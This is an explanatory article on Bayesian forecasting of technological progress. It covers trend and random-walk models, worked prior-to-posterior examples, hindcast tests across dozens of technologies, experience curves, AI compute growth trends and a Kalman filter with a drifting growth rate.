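# Bayesian time-series forecasting of technological progress, from computing growth to transformative AI

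## What is a Bayesian forecast of a technology trend?

Technology forecasting estimates how good, cheap or widespread a technology will be at some future date. Most of it relies on expert opinion, which can be wrong in the same direction for a long time. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives the example of American nuclear power, whose forecast costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. Statistical forecasts instead use a time series, which is a record of past measurements in order of time, such as the price of a solar panel each year or the number of transistors on a chip. A Bayesian forecast combines the time series with an explicit statement of what the forecaster believed beforehand. It produces a probability distribution over possible futures, where a simpler method would give one number.

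Forecasters usually plot the logarithm of a technology series. A watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 (in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013. On an ordinary chart, nearly all of that fall appears in the early years, and the rest is a flat line along the bottom. On a logarithmic chart, equal ratios take up equal distances, so a technology that improves by the same percentage every year traces a straight line, and a 15% setback looks the same size whether the technology stands at 10 or at 10,000. The slope of the line is the log growth rate, the yearly change in the natural logarithm. At a rate of 0.35, the quantity is multiplied by e^0.35, or about 1.42, every year. It doubles roughly every two years, the pace that Gordon Moore of Intel predicted for transistors on a chip.

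### A line or a walk

No real series lies exactly on a straight line, and there are two common ways to describe how it strays. Write yₜ for the logarithm of performance in year t, μ for the growth rate and eₜ for that year's random shock. A fixed trend line with noise around it is

yₜ = y₀ + μt + eₜ

and a random walk with drift is

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + eₜ.

The two models have similar formulas but make different predictions after a bad year. Suppose a fire at a key factory holds performance back. In the first model, the shock affects only that year, and the series returns to its trend line the next. In the second, each year starts from where the last one ended, so the loss is permanent and shocks accumulate. Forecasts from the first model start from the trend line, while those from the second start from the latest measurement.

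The choice between a trend line and a random walk strongly affects how sure a forecaster can be. In *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, Clements and Hendry (2000) worked out each model's error when it is right and when it is wrong. If the growth rate is known exactly, the trend line's error variance is the same at every horizon, while the random walk's rises in proportion to the horizon. They also simulated series of 100 periods with growth of 2.5% a period and shocks of 5%. When the series was a random walk, fitting a trend line gave a standard error for the growth rate of about 0.04 percentage points, but the estimates actually varied by about 0.51 points, twelve times as much. The opposite mistake, fitting a random walk to a series that followed a trend line, overstated the uncertainty about tenfold.

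Forecasters often cannot tell which model is right, and then they have some reason to prefer the random walk, because its forecasts, when wrong, are usually too cautious. Farmer and Lafond chose the random walk for their collection of technologies because it forecast better on average, especially at short range, but most of their series were much too short (often 15 or 20 points) for the standard statistical tests to distinguish the two models.

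### Ten years of an imaginary technology

The following example is an invention, and no real technology has these numbers. It uses the random walk with drift.

Before looking at any data, a forecaster thinks the technology will probably grow at about the Moore's-law pace, but would not be surprised by much slower or faster growth. She expresses this as a normal distribution for μ with mean 0.35 and standard deviation 0.10, which puts 95% of the probability between about 0.15 and 0.55. This is her prior, the distribution she holds over an unknown quantity before using the data. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume she also knows that the yearly shocks are independent and normal, with standard deviation 0.15. She then sees ten years of growth averaging 0.45 a year, which amounts to a 90-fold improvement over the decade.

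The likelihood is the probability of these data under each possible value of μ. If the true rate were μ, the average of ten yearly changes would scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.15/√10, or about 0.047. An observed average of 0.45 would therefore be ordinary if μ were 0.43, but very unlikely if μ were 0.25, since it would be more than four standard deviations away.

Bayes' theorem joins the two pieces:

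posterior ∝ likelihood × prior.

The posterior is the distribution over μ after the data have come in. When prior and likelihood are both normal, so is the posterior, and the calculation comes down to a weighted average. The weights are precisions, that is, one divided by the variance:

- The prior has precision 1/0.10² = 100.
- The ten years of data have precision 10/0.15² = 444.4.
- The posterior precision is their sum, 544.4, so its standard deviation is 1/√544.4 = 0.043.
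- The posterior mean is (100 × 0.35 + 444.4 × 0.45)/544.4 = 0.432.

The data have moved the forecaster's estimate most of the way from 0.35 to 0.45. A single year of data has precision 1/0.15² = 44.4, so her prior, with precision 100, counts for as much as 2.25 years of observation. Her 95% credible interval, the range that holds 95% of the posterior probability, now runs from 0.35 to 0.52, which corresponds to doubling times from two years down to sixteen months.

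So far this concerns the growth rate, which nobody will ever observe directly. What she wants is the level of the technology ten years on, and for that she needs the posterior predictive distribution: the distribution over future observations, averaged over everything the posterior leaves uncertain. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, a large collective review of the field, write it as an integral:

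p(future | data) = ∫ p(future | μ, data) × p(μ | data) dμ.

In most real problems a computer has to approximate this. It draws a growth rate from the posterior, draws ten years of shocks, adds them up, and repeats the exercise many thousands of times. Here the normal distributions allow a shortcut. The expected log growth over ten years is 10 × 0.432 = 4.32, and its variance has two parts:

- Future shocks contribute 10 × 0.15² = 0.225.
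- Uncertainty about the rate contributes 10² × 0.043² = 0.184.

The first part, from yearly shocks, grows in proportion to the horizon, and the second, from uncertainty about the rate, grows with the horizon's square. Shocks are independent, so good and bad years partly cancel, but an error in the rate repeats every year and adds up. If the true rate is 0.04 lower than the forecaster thinks, the forecast is off by 0.04 after one year and by 0.40 after ten.

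The total variance is 0.409 and the standard deviation 0.639. The median forecast is e^4.32, about a 75-fold improvement, and the 95% interval runs from e^(4.32 − 1.96 × 0.639) to e^(4.32 + 1.96 × 0.639), or from about 21-fold to 262-fold. Other horizons follow in the same way:

| Years ahead | Median improvement | 95% interval | Share of variance due to the unknown rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5-fold | 1.1 to 2.1 | 8% |
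| 5 | 8.7-fold | 4.0 to 19 | 29% |
| 10 | 75-fold | 21 to 262 | 45% |
| 20 | 5,600-fold | 660 to 47,000 | 62% |

A little after year twelve, the unknown rate becomes a larger source of forecast uncertainty than the shocks. If the forecaster had treated 0.432 as the true rate, her ten-year interval would have been 30 to 190, which is much too narrow.

The median is the usual headline figure for such forecasts because a few very fast futures pull the mean upwards. The mean of the ten-year distribution is about 92-fold, and the gap between the mean and the median widens with the horizon. Farmer and Lafond forecast the median partly because it does not depend on an estimate of the variance.

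### From a level to a date

People who plan around a technology often care more about when it will pass some threshold, such as the price at which it undercuts a rival, than about its level in a given year. We can use the predictive distribution for this too. Suppose the imaginary technology becomes useful for some purpose once it is 100 times better than today. On the log scale the threshold is ln 100 = 4.61, which is 0.45 standard deviations above the ten-year forecast of 4.32. Under a normal distribution, this gives the technology about a 33% chance of being above the threshold after ten years.

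The crossing date is the date at which the series *first* passes the threshold. The chance of a crossing by the end of year ten is higher than the 33% chance that the series is above the threshold at that point, because the series can pass 100-fold in year nine and fall back before year ten ends. The difference is small in this example. With continuous measurement, the chance of a crossing within ten years would be about 34%. With one reading a year, it would be barely above 33%, because growth is so fast compared with the shocks that a year of decline is rare. The gap can be large for a series with slow growth and large shocks.

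Repeating the calculation for every year gives a distribution of crossing dates. The imaginary technology has a 10% chance of reaching 100-fold by about year 9, a 50% chance by year 10.7 and a 90% chance by year 13. The middle 80% of the forecast for its level in year 10 runs from about 33-fold to 170-fold, a factor of about five. The middle 80% of crossing dates spans only about four years, because the technology improves fivefold in a little under four years. For a slowly growing technology, the same spread in level would mean a spread of decades in the date.

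### Four sources of uncertainty

The interval from 21 to 262 is probably too narrow for any real technology, even though it looks wide. Forecast intervals are usually too narrow. Hyndsight's *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), a post on a forecasting blog, reports a test of one common family of models on data not used to fit them, in which intervals meant to contain the outcome 95% of the time contained it only 71% to 87% of the time. The post attributes this to missing sources of uncertainty. Four such sources are useful to separate for technology trends.

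Every method includes the uncertainty from **future shocks**, such as fires, shortages and lucky breaks. This uncertainty would remain even if the forecaster knew the growth rate perfectly.

**Unknown parameters** are the quantities she has to estimate. The example has just one, the growth rate, and uncertainty about it accounts for nearly half of the ten-year variance. Standard software often leaves this uncertainty out, according to Hyndsight. In one widely used package, two functions fit the same random walk with drift, but only one allows for uncertainty in the drift. A real forecaster would not know the size of the shocks either. When Farmer and Lafond estimate that too, the forecast distribution changes from a normal to a Student t, which has fatter tails. The expected squared error, measured against the estimated size of the shocks, rises by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is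 the number of yearly changes in the fit. The factor is 1.29 with ten changes and 2 with five.

**Measurement error** is the gap between the recorded series and the quantity one wanted to measure. Some of it is plain inaccuracy, but much of it arises because the unit being measured changes over time. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is more or less the same good in every decade, but televisions kept improving, and Farmer and Lafond still had to treat their price as one series. Errors in the latest reading do the most harm because they affect both the starting point and the estimated growth rate. The average of ten yearly changes is the last log value minus the first, divided by ten, so the readings in between have no effect on it. If the last reading in the example were 20% too high, the forecaster would start from too high a level and overestimate the growth rate, and her ten-year forecast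 of the level would be 39% too high. Petropoulos and colleagues name a wrongly measured starting point as one of the two main causes of systematic forecast failure.

The other cause on their list is an unexpected shift in the process, which belongs under the **choice of model**. Hyndsight separates the question of whether the model describes the past from the question of whether past patterns will continue. The two are hard to tell apart when a technology series is short. The random walk in the example assumes a constant growth rate, and its 95% interval depends on that assumption. Suppose the rate drops to 0.20 after three more years because engineers have used up the easy improvements. The technology would then typically end the decade about 15 times better than today, which is below the 95% interval even though the interval was calculated correctly. Some models let the rate drift, which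 makes their long-range intervals much wider.

### What the prior buys

A forecaster who distrusts priors can instead fit the trend by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the growth rate that makes the observed data most probable (here 0.45), and then build an interval by bootstrapping. The online textbook chapter *3.5 Prediction intervals* describes the basic method, which assumes that future errors will resemble past ones. The forecaster simulates one possible future by drawing from the past errors, repeats this many times, and takes the interval from the percentiles of the results. This accounts for future shocks, but to include uncertainty about the growth rate she must also refit the trend to many resampled versions of the history.

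For the random walk, the Bayesian and non-Bayesian forecasts are similar. Clements and Hendry give the error variance of the non-Bayesian forecast as hσ²(1 + h/T), where h is the horizon, σ the size of the shocks and T the number of years in the data. The Bayesian forecast in the example follows the same formula with T = 12.25 instead of 10, because the prior counts as an extra 2.25 years of data. A flat prior, which favours no growth rate over any other, adds no years. With that prior, the median after ten years is 90-fold, the interval is 24 to 335, and the chance of exceeding 100-fold is 44%.

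So the prior has moved that chance from 44% to 33%. Whether this improves the forecast depends on where the prior came from. If it summarises how dozens of comparable technologies have behaved, it adds information that ten data points lack. If it is a hunch, the forecast is partly a hunch. A colleague who is surer of the Moore's-law pace, and so uses a prior standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.10, gets 16% from the same data. With a hundred years of growth at 0.45, the two forecasters would nearly agree (medians of 88-fold and 83-fold for the next decade), but few technologies have a record that long. A Bayesian forecast states the prior explicitly, so the colleague can change it and see how the result changes.

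A poor choice of model is harder to correct. Petropoulos and colleagues describe the standard method, Bayesian model averaging, in which the forecaster runs several models and weights each one by its posterior probability. They note that this assumes the true process is among the models. If the forecaster gives the slowdown described above a 20% prior probability, the chance of being above 100-fold falls from 33% to 26%. But the ten years of data cannot change the 20%, because the slowdown lies in the future and both models assign the same probability to the past. That number has to come from another source, such as engineering knowledge or the history of other technologies.

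## How accurate have extrapolations of exponential progress been?

Forecasters can use the history of other technologies to set a prior and to measure how large a method's errors would have been on series whose later course we now know. Farmer and Lafond used it to test the random walk with drift, and their tables also contain most of the information needed to set a prior.

### Fifty-three technologies

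Most of Farmer and Lafond's data come from the Performance Curve Database, a collection of cost histories at the Santa Fe Institute. A series got into the database mainly because somebody had published it. After removing near-duplicates, they had 66 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer, milk and several dozen industrial chemicals. They then dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall (a one-sided test at the 10% level), including crude oil, petrol, maize, cane sugar and nuclear electricity.

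The 53 remaining technologies improved at very different speeds. In the median case, the logarithm of cost fell by 0.07 a year. It fell by 0.12 or less for 48 of the technologies, and by between 0.36 and 0.84 for the other five (laser diodes, DRAM memory chips, transistors, hard disks and DNA sequencing).

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, which means forecasting from the early part of a series and scoring the forecasts on the later part. For each technology, they picked a year, fitted the model to the five most recent yearly changes, and forecast every later year in the record. They then moved forward one year and repeated the process. This gave 8,212 forecasts, of which they used the 6,391 for 20 years ahead or less. They chose such a short history, only five changes, to get many forecasts to score. A forecaster who wanted accuracy would use more.

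### How the errors grow

Here m is the number of yearly changes in the fit, τ is the number of years ahead, and K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The estimated drift μ̂ is the average of the m changes. As in the imaginary example, the error variance is the sum of τK² from future shocks and τ²K²/m from the unknown drift. This sum, K²(τ + τ²/m), is Clements and Hendry's formula in different notation.

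Technologies differ in how noisy they are, so Farmer and Lafond measure each error in units of the estimated shock size K̂. With the factor (m − 1)/(m − 3) for having to estimate K, this gives

E[(error/K̂)²] = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

Some values of the formula show how much a longer history helps:

| Years ahead | 5 changes | 16 changes | 33 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
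| 5 | 20 | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 60 | 19 | 14 |
| 20 | 200 | 52 | 34 |

Dividing each forecast error by K̂√(τ + τ²/m) makes short series usable. If the model is right, the normalized errors follow a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom for any technology and horizon. Thousands of errors, including those from a three-year forecast for beer and a fifteen-year forecast for memory chips, can then be pooled to test a single predicted distribution.

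The errors did grow with the horizon roughly as the formula says, but they were too big. The observed squared errors were about twice the predicted ones, far outside what chance would allow. To repair this, Farmer and Lafond let part of each shock carry over into the following year:

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = μ + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁.

Here vₜ is the new shock and θ is the fraction of last year's shock that carries over into this year. We should expect some carry-over because many of the yearly figures are averages over the year, and averaging alone produces it. When θ is positive, good years tend to follow good years, so the shocks cancel less and the forecast errors are larger.

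The right value of θ is less clear. Estimates from the individual series average about 0.25, but with that value the predicted errors are still too small, and the tests reject it at roughly the 1% level or below. A value of 0.63 matches the observed errors, and with it the errors from all technologies and horizons fall close to a single Student curve. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to get the size of the errors right, so agreement in size is weak evidence for the model. It is stronger evidence that one value fits 20 horizons together, with errors only a little larger than predicted at one and two years. Still, the gap between 0.25 and 0.63 suggests that the higher value reflects something besides carried-over shocks, possibly shifting growth rates. Some evidence points against shifting growth rates, since lengthening the fit from 4 changes to 16 reduced the errors about as much as it should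 if growth rates were constant.

The cost of polyvinyl chloride, a common plastic, fell by about 7% a year, with yearly shocks of about 6%. Given six years of such data and treating the shock size as known, the corrected formula predicts that the cost will halve in ten years, with a 95% interval from a fall of nearly 80% to a rise of 15%. With seventeen years of data, the interval still runs from a fall of 74% to a fall of 6%. The trend is real and useful, but for a slow technology it takes a long record to rule out a decade of no progress. The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, technologies improved somewhat more slowly than predicted, though few series reach that far.

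### The same formula from Bayes' theorem

Farmer and Lafond treated the drift and the shock size as fixed numbers, without a prior, and worked out how estimates of them would scatter. If the shocks are uncorrelated, however, a Bayesian gets exactly the same forecast by using a prior that is flat over the drift μ and the logarithm of the variance K². This prior gives equal weight to every order of magnitude of noise, and its density over μ and K² is proportional to 1/K².

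Multiplying this prior by the normal likelihood of the m observed changes gives the posterior:

p(μ, K² | data) ∝ (K²)^(−m/2 − 1) × exp{−[(m − 1)K̂² + m(μ − μ̂)²] / 2K²}.

The rest takes three steps.

1. For any given K, the posterior for μ is normal with mean μ̂ and variance K²/m. Integrating μ out leaves (m − 1)K̂²/K² with a chi-squared distribution on m − 1 degrees of freedom.
2. For any given K, the future level is the latest level plus τμ plus τ shocks. So it is normal around yₜ + τμ̂, and its variance is τ²K²/m + τK², or K²(τ + τ²/m).
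3. Averaging that normal distribution over the posterior for K turns it into a Student t:

(yₜ₊τ − yₜ − τμ̂) / (K̂√(τ + τ²/m)) ~ t(m − 1).

This is the curve from the hindcasts. The original derivation treats the parameters as fixed and the data as varying from sample to sample, while the Bayesian one treats the data as fixed and the parameters as uncertain, but both give identical intervals. The hindcasts therefore test the Bayesian model too, and they show that its intervals are also too narrow and would need to be about 1.4 times as wide (the square root of two) to match the errors. The version with correlated shocks has no exact Bayesian equivalent of this kind. It keeps the simple forecast and widens only the error around it, using an approximation that is excellent with more than 30 changes and rough with five. A full Bayesian treatment would also put a prior on θ.

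### The solar forecast

Farmer and Lafond applied the corrected model to solar modules, using 33 yearly changes up to 2013. The natural log of the price fell by an average of 0.10 a year, and the yearly shocks had a standard deviation of 0.15. Starting from $0.82 a watt in 2013, their formula gives a median price of $0.15 in 2030, in 2013 dollars, with a 95% interval from $0.02 to $1.13. They put the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. The same calculation with uncorrelated shocks gives 1.3%, so the correction based on the hindcasts raises the estimated chance of a price increase about fourfold.

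They also compare solar with a hypothetical technology that starts at a third of its cost and does not get cheaper on average. The probability that solar is cheaper reaches 50% after about 11 years, in 2024. If the other technology's cost fluctuates more, the probability rises more gradually but still reaches 50% in 2024.

Module prices have kept falling since 2013, but this supports the forecast only slightly because its range was so wide. For 2026 it has a median of $0.22 and a 95% interval from $0.04 to $1.21. Prices could have fallen twice as fast as before, or hardly at all, and stayed within that range. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) refitted the trend to 41 years of prices instead of 34 and estimated a decline of 0.121 a year. Given the paper's date, most of the seven added years must lie before 1980, so the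 faster rate barely tests the forecast. The record on the other technologies remains the better reason to trust the interval.

### A prior from those technologies

A hierarchical model can use the 53 cost histories to set a prior for a new technology's drift. It estimates the distribution of drifts across technologies with a record, then treats the new technology's drift as a draw from that distribution. This is more realistic than a flat prior, under which a 90% annual fall in cost is as plausible beforehand as a 5% fall.

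Farmer and Lafond give every technology the same value of θ (complete pooling), because estimates from a handful of years are so noisy that a shared value forecasts better, even though it is probably wrong for each technology. They estimate the drift and the shock size from each technology's own history (no pooling). A hierarchical prior would pool partially across technologies.

Suppose a new plastic has shown five yearly cost reductions averaging 0.15, and take the shock size as known at 0.10. With a flat prior the estimated rate stays at 0.15, and cost should fall 4.5-fold in ten years, with a 95% interval from 1.5-fold to 13-fold. Among the 48 slower technologies the rates average 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.03. (A careful model would shrink that spread a little, since part of it is estimation error.) Using this as the prior:

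- The prior has precision 1/0.03² = 1,111.
- The five years of data have precision 5/0.10² = 500.
- The posterior mean is (1,111 × 0.06 + 500 × 0.15)/1,611 = 0.088.

The ten-year forecast is now for a smaller fall, 2.4-fold, with an interval from 1.1-fold to 5.3-fold. Five good years have changed the forecaster's estimate, but she suspects from the record of other materials that the speed was partly luck.

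These results depend on which technologies count as comparable. A memory chip belongs with the five fast ones, so the prior above would greatly underestimate its progress. Pooling all 53 technologies into one normal distribution is no better. That distribution would have a mean of 0.11 and a standard deviation of 0.15, which gives costs a 24% chance of rising and describes neither group. A forecaster who does not yet know whether her technology will improve should also restore oil, sugar and nuclear power to the sample.

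The shock size K can have an informed prior too. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks, with K roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of decline. They had not expected this and offer two guesses: technological investment may trade off risk against return, or rapid improvement may amplify fluctuations. At the Moore's-law pace of 0.35, K would be about 0.29, nearly double the 0.15 of the imaginary technology in the previous section, so that example was unusually smooth. Knowing roughly how noisy a technology should be would remove much of the penalty (m − 1)/(m − 3).

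Farmer and Lafond did not test a prior of this kind. A fair hindcast would require rebuilding the prior for each starting year, using only the data available then and leaving out the technology being forecast.

### Does production predict better than time?

Time does not make anything cheaper, and many engineers would rather forecast cost from experience. In 1936 Theodore Wright observed that the cost of building aeroplanes fell by a constant fraction with every doubling of the number ever built. This relation is called an experience curve, or Wright's law. Lafond and colleagues wrote it in yearly changes, with y for the logarithm of cost and x for the logarithm of cumulative production:

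yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = ω(xₜ − xₜ₋₁) + noise.

Lafond and colleagues hindcast 51 technologies in the same way as before, again with five changes per fit. They excluded DNA sequencing because it had no production data, and electric ranges because their production had not grown. Few production records go back to the first unit, so they estimated the missing early production by assuming that it had grown at a constant rate. They gave the experience curve a large advantage by using each technology's true future production in its forecasts, while the time trend's forecasts used no future data.

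Even so, the experience curve was only slightly more accurate. The two methods usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. The reason is that production itself tends to grow exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate r, then a fixed fall in cost per doubling is also a fixed fall per year, with μ = ωr, and no data can tell the two laws apart. The equation for the forecast error makes the same point:

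E[error²] = σ²(τ + (τ²/m) × r_f² / (s² + r_p²)),

where σ is the size of the noise, r_p and r_f are the past and future growth rates of cumulative production, and s measures how much its past growth varied. Experience has an edge when s is large, because a history of surges and lulls shows how cost responds to production. But adding up production over the years smooths it. When production grows by 10% a year, give or take 10 points, Lafond and colleagues' approximation implies that cumulative production varies in its growth by only about 2 points.

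For solar modules, the two laws predict almost the same rate of decline. Cost fell by about 23% per doubling of cumulative production. If production keeps growing at its past log rate of 0.32 a year, that implies a decline in log cost of 0.1209 a year, against 0.1213 from the time trend. But production might not keep growing at that rate, so anyone who uses an experience curve to forecast a date also has to choose a forecast of production, and these can differ widely. Farmer and Lafond note that a simple extrapolation had solar energy supplying 20% of the world's energy by 2027, while a high-renewables scenario from the International Energy Agency had solar panels supplying 16% of the world's electricity in 2050.

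Some other comparisons have favoured production more. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a systematic review by Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), describes a 2012 test on 62 technologies in which forecasts based on production were more accurate than those based on time over longer horizons. Lafond and colleagues saw a hint of the same pattern but had too few long-horizon forecasts to conclude much from it. They also cite a 2008 study by Stephan Alberth that found experience curves vastly superior, and a 2013 study by Béla Nagy and others, on data close to their own, that found the two methods roughly equal.

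The choice of model matters most for policy. If building more panels makes them cheaper, a subsidy can speed up the fall in cost, an effect that a time trend cannot represent. But cheaper panels also sell better, so the same correlation would appear if lower costs drove production, and hindcasts cannot determine which way the causation runs.

### Other methods

Good tests of any extrapolation method are scarce. Tsai and colleagues found 5,498 records published between 1990 and 2022, of which 327 looked relevant from titles and abstracts. Only 25 described their methods and data clearly and scored their forecasts against data not used to fit them. Several of the 25 forecast patent counts or the dates of new fighter jets and tanks rather than cost or performance.

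No method is best across the 25. A model called "step and wait" beat Moore's law and several others on the last five years of data for 25 technologies. Equations borrowed from ecology, which link a product to one of its components, beat Moore's law for concrete skyscrapers and passenger aircraft. In these cases the researchers were testing models they had proposed themselves, so the results should be read with some caution. The tests can also be tiny. One comparison of three methods, on the efficiency of light-emitting diodes, fitted them to the years 1999–2002 and scored them on 2003–2006. Tsai and colleagues think it is too early to say whether newer hybrids with machine learning are better than the traditional methods.

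*Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond 2025), a chapter for a Santa Fe Institute volume, brings together a decade of models from the Oxford group behind the random-walk hindcasts. On an INET Oxford project page, also titled *Forecasting technological progress*, the group summarizes its findings by saying that progress in many technologies is persistent enough to forecast. The group seems right to say "many" rather than "all", since the evidence comes from an unusual set of technologies.

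### What the hindcasts leave out

Farmer and Lafond chose their 53 technologies by looking at the whole of each series, including the years that the hindcasts then predicted, which a forecaster in 1960 could not have done. Nuclear power and solar cells came into use at almost the same time, with the first commercial reactor in 1956 and the first solar-powered satellite in 1958, but only solar passed the filter. It isn't obvious that this filtering makes the error formula look more accurate than it is, because the formula allows for a drift near zero and might have fitted sugar or oil quite well. But the filter removes many of the cases in which a technology improves for some years and then loses those gains, so we can't tell from the hindcasts how common such cases are. Farmer and Lafond repeated the analysis 10,000 times on random halves of their collection and got the same pattern, but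 every half came from the same filtered 53. The database was also selective before they filtered it, which they could not control. Lafond and colleagues warn that it consists of examples from the literature on experience curves, and that its sample bias is probably strong.

The total of 6,391 forecasts overstates the amount of evidence, because long series yield far more forecasts than short ones. The series lengths that Farmer and Lafond list imply that milk alone, with 79 yearly readings, supplies a fifth of the forecasts. Milk, aluminium, magnesium, transistors, memory chips and solar modules together supply 55%. Only nine of the 53 series are long enough for even one 20-year forecast. However, giving every technology equal weight did not change the results qualitatively. The significance tests also account for the overlap between forecasts from the same series, because Farmer and Lafond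 ran them on simulated datasets with the same overlaps.

However, those simulations draw each technology's shocks separately, while real technologies share shocks. Of the 53 technologies in the collection, 39 are chemicals or metals, which all depend on energy prices and the state of the economy. A bad year for all of them would count as 39 independent misses. Much of the chemical data comes from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, one year before the first oil crisis, so those data don't include the kind of shared shock that would have tested the method hardest.

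Breaks in trend are the remaining difficulty. Farmer and Lafond see several clear breaks in their data and note that the hindcast errors already include their effect. This accounts for breaks as large and as frequent as those in the sample, but series of 15 or 20 years are unlikely to contain many technologies that are close to a physical limit or whose growth changed permanently. Lafond and colleagues also found signs that something in the model shifts. The θ-like parameter that best matched their errors was about 0.4, twice the average from individual series, and it varied with the length of the fitting period and the maximum forecast horizon. A constant growth rate is also doubtful over longer spans. Studies of computing across many decades find that improvement has sped up, and Farmer and Lafond accept that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less.

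## How do models of computing growth let the rate change?

Computing has improved quickly for many decades, but not at a steady pace. *Measuring Moore's Law* reports that microprocessor speed grew very rapidly in the late 1990s and much more slowly after 2000. Pillai (2013), which covers 1971 to 2008, also describes an acceleration followed by a slowdown. A Federal Reserve research note (2015) showed that the price of data storage equipment fell more moderately from 2009, though still rapidly. A model with one constant growth rate can only average over such changes, while the alternatives let the rate itself change.

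### Four measures of computing

In 1965, Gordon Moore plotted seven years of data on the number of components on a chip and extended the line for another ten, as the National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) recounts. He first expected the number to double every year, but in 1975 he revised this to every two years.

AI forecasters more often use three other quantities: the computation a dollar buys, the performance of the largest AI clusters, and the computation used to train a model. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) fitted a trend in cluster performance to 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started running. The research organisation Epoch AI gives figures for the other two quantities in its *Trends in AI* dashboard, which it updated in November 2026.

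| Quantity | Growth per year | Log growth rate | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip (Moore's prediction) | 1.4-fold | 0.35 | 2 years | from 1975 |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | 0.40 | 1.7 years | 2023–2025 |
| Performance of leading AI clusters | 2.5-fold | 0.92 | 9 months | 2019–2025 |
| Computation to train frontier language models | 5-fold | 1.61 | 5 months | since 2020 |

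The four growth rates differ because each quantity has causes that the others lack. A cluster's performance is the number of chips multiplied by the performance of each chip, and Pilz and colleagues found that both factors grew about 1.6-fold a year. Much of the combined 2.5-fold annual growth came from higher spending. The hardware cost of the leading clusters rose 1.9-fold a year, so performance per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year.

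Training computation also depends on how long a training run lasts, which Epoch AI estimates has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Multiplying 2.5 by 1.4 gives 3.5, still short of 5. Part of the gap probably comes from company clusters, which grew 2.7-fold a year, faster than public ones, and part from a switch to less precise arithmetic, which gets more operations out of the same chip. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. Once runs stop getting longer, 5-fold growth would drop to about 3.6-fold, unless developers used more chips to compensate.

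The choice of sample also affects the measured rate. Pilz and colleagues started their fit in 2019, and several large systems from 2017 and 2018 lie well above their trend line. They estimate that their data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI measures the capacity of the largest AI data center instead, and finds that it has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. This could mean that growth has sped up, but the series covers only two years and includes only the largest data center at any given time.

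The published uncertainty about these rates is fairly small. The 90% range is 2.4- to 2.7-fold for the clusters and, according to Epoch AI, 4- to 6-fold for training computation. For chip performance per dollar, Epoch AI used bootstrapping and got a range of 1.36- to 1.66-fold. Pilz and colleagues used regression for the clusters. Neither put a prior on the growth rate, but a reasonable prior would change such precise estimates only slightly. A larger omission is that the ranges describe an average past rate and don't account for how it might change. Pilz and colleagues extrapolate their trend to June 2030, when the leading cluster would be about 100 times as powerful as in March 2025. It would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power, the output of nine nuclear reactors. A forecaster who carried forward only the uncertainty in the fitted rate would predict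 99- to 184-fold growth over those five years, which is far too narrow a range for a project of this size.

### A growth rate that drifts

The local linear trend model adds one equation to the random walk with drift, so that the growth rate also follows a random walk:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μₜ₋₁ + eₜ

μₜ = μₜ₋₁ + ηₜ.

As before, yₜ is the logarithm of performance and eₜ is the year's shock to it. The new term ηₜ is a shock to the growth rate. A factory fire belongs in eₜ, since it costs a year's progress once. The discovery of a better manufacturing process belongs in ηₜ, since it speeds up every later year. If the data contain measurement error, a third equation links the recorded value zₜ to the true level:

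zₜ = yₜ + uₜ.

In this state-space model, the level and the rate are hidden, and the forecaster sees only the noisy reading. The Kalman filter estimates both, one reading at a time. The imaginary technology from the opening example has a prior for the rate with mean 0.35 and standard deviation 0.10, and yearly shocks of 0.15. In this version, the rate also receives yearly shocks of 0.05, and each reading has a measurement error of 0.10. The starting level is known to be 0, and the first reading is 0.45.

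1. **Predict.** The expected level is 0 + 0.35 = 0.35. Its variance is 0.10² + 0.15² = 0.0325, from the unknown rate and the yearly shock. The expected rate stays at 0.35, but its variance rises to 0.10² + 0.05² = 0.0125 because the rate may have moved.
2. **Compare.** The reading is 0.10 higher than predicted. The variance of this gap is 0.0325 + 0.10² = 0.0425, which includes the measurement error.
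3. **Correct the level.** The level accounts for 0.0325/0.0425, or 76%, of the variance of the gap, so the estimate moves up by 76% of 0.10, to 0.426. The filter attributes the remaining 24% to measurement error.
4. **Correct the rate.** A high reading is also some evidence of a high rate. The covariance between the rate and the predicted level is 0.10² = 0.01, so the rate moves up by 0.01/0.0425, or 24%, of the gap, to 0.374.
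5. **Reduce the variances.** The variance of the level falls to 0.0325 × (1 − 0.76) = 0.0076, and that of the rate to 0.0125 − 0.01²/0.0425 = 0.0101.

These estimates become the starting point for the next year. If the shocks are normal and their sizes are known, the result is exactly the Bayesian posterior. The rate's standard deviation is about 0.10 both before and after this first reading, because the drift added about as much uncertainty as the reading removed.

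Letting the rate drift also gives the newest data more weight. If growth is measured without error, a forecaster who assumes a constant rate gives the first year's growth a weight of 31%, but gives the tenth year's only 8%, because the estimate already draws on nine earlier years. With a drifting rate, the newest year's weight settles at 28%, and the weight of any given year then halves about every two years. The estimated rate therefore responds quickly to a real slowdown, but also to a few years of low growth that occur by chance.

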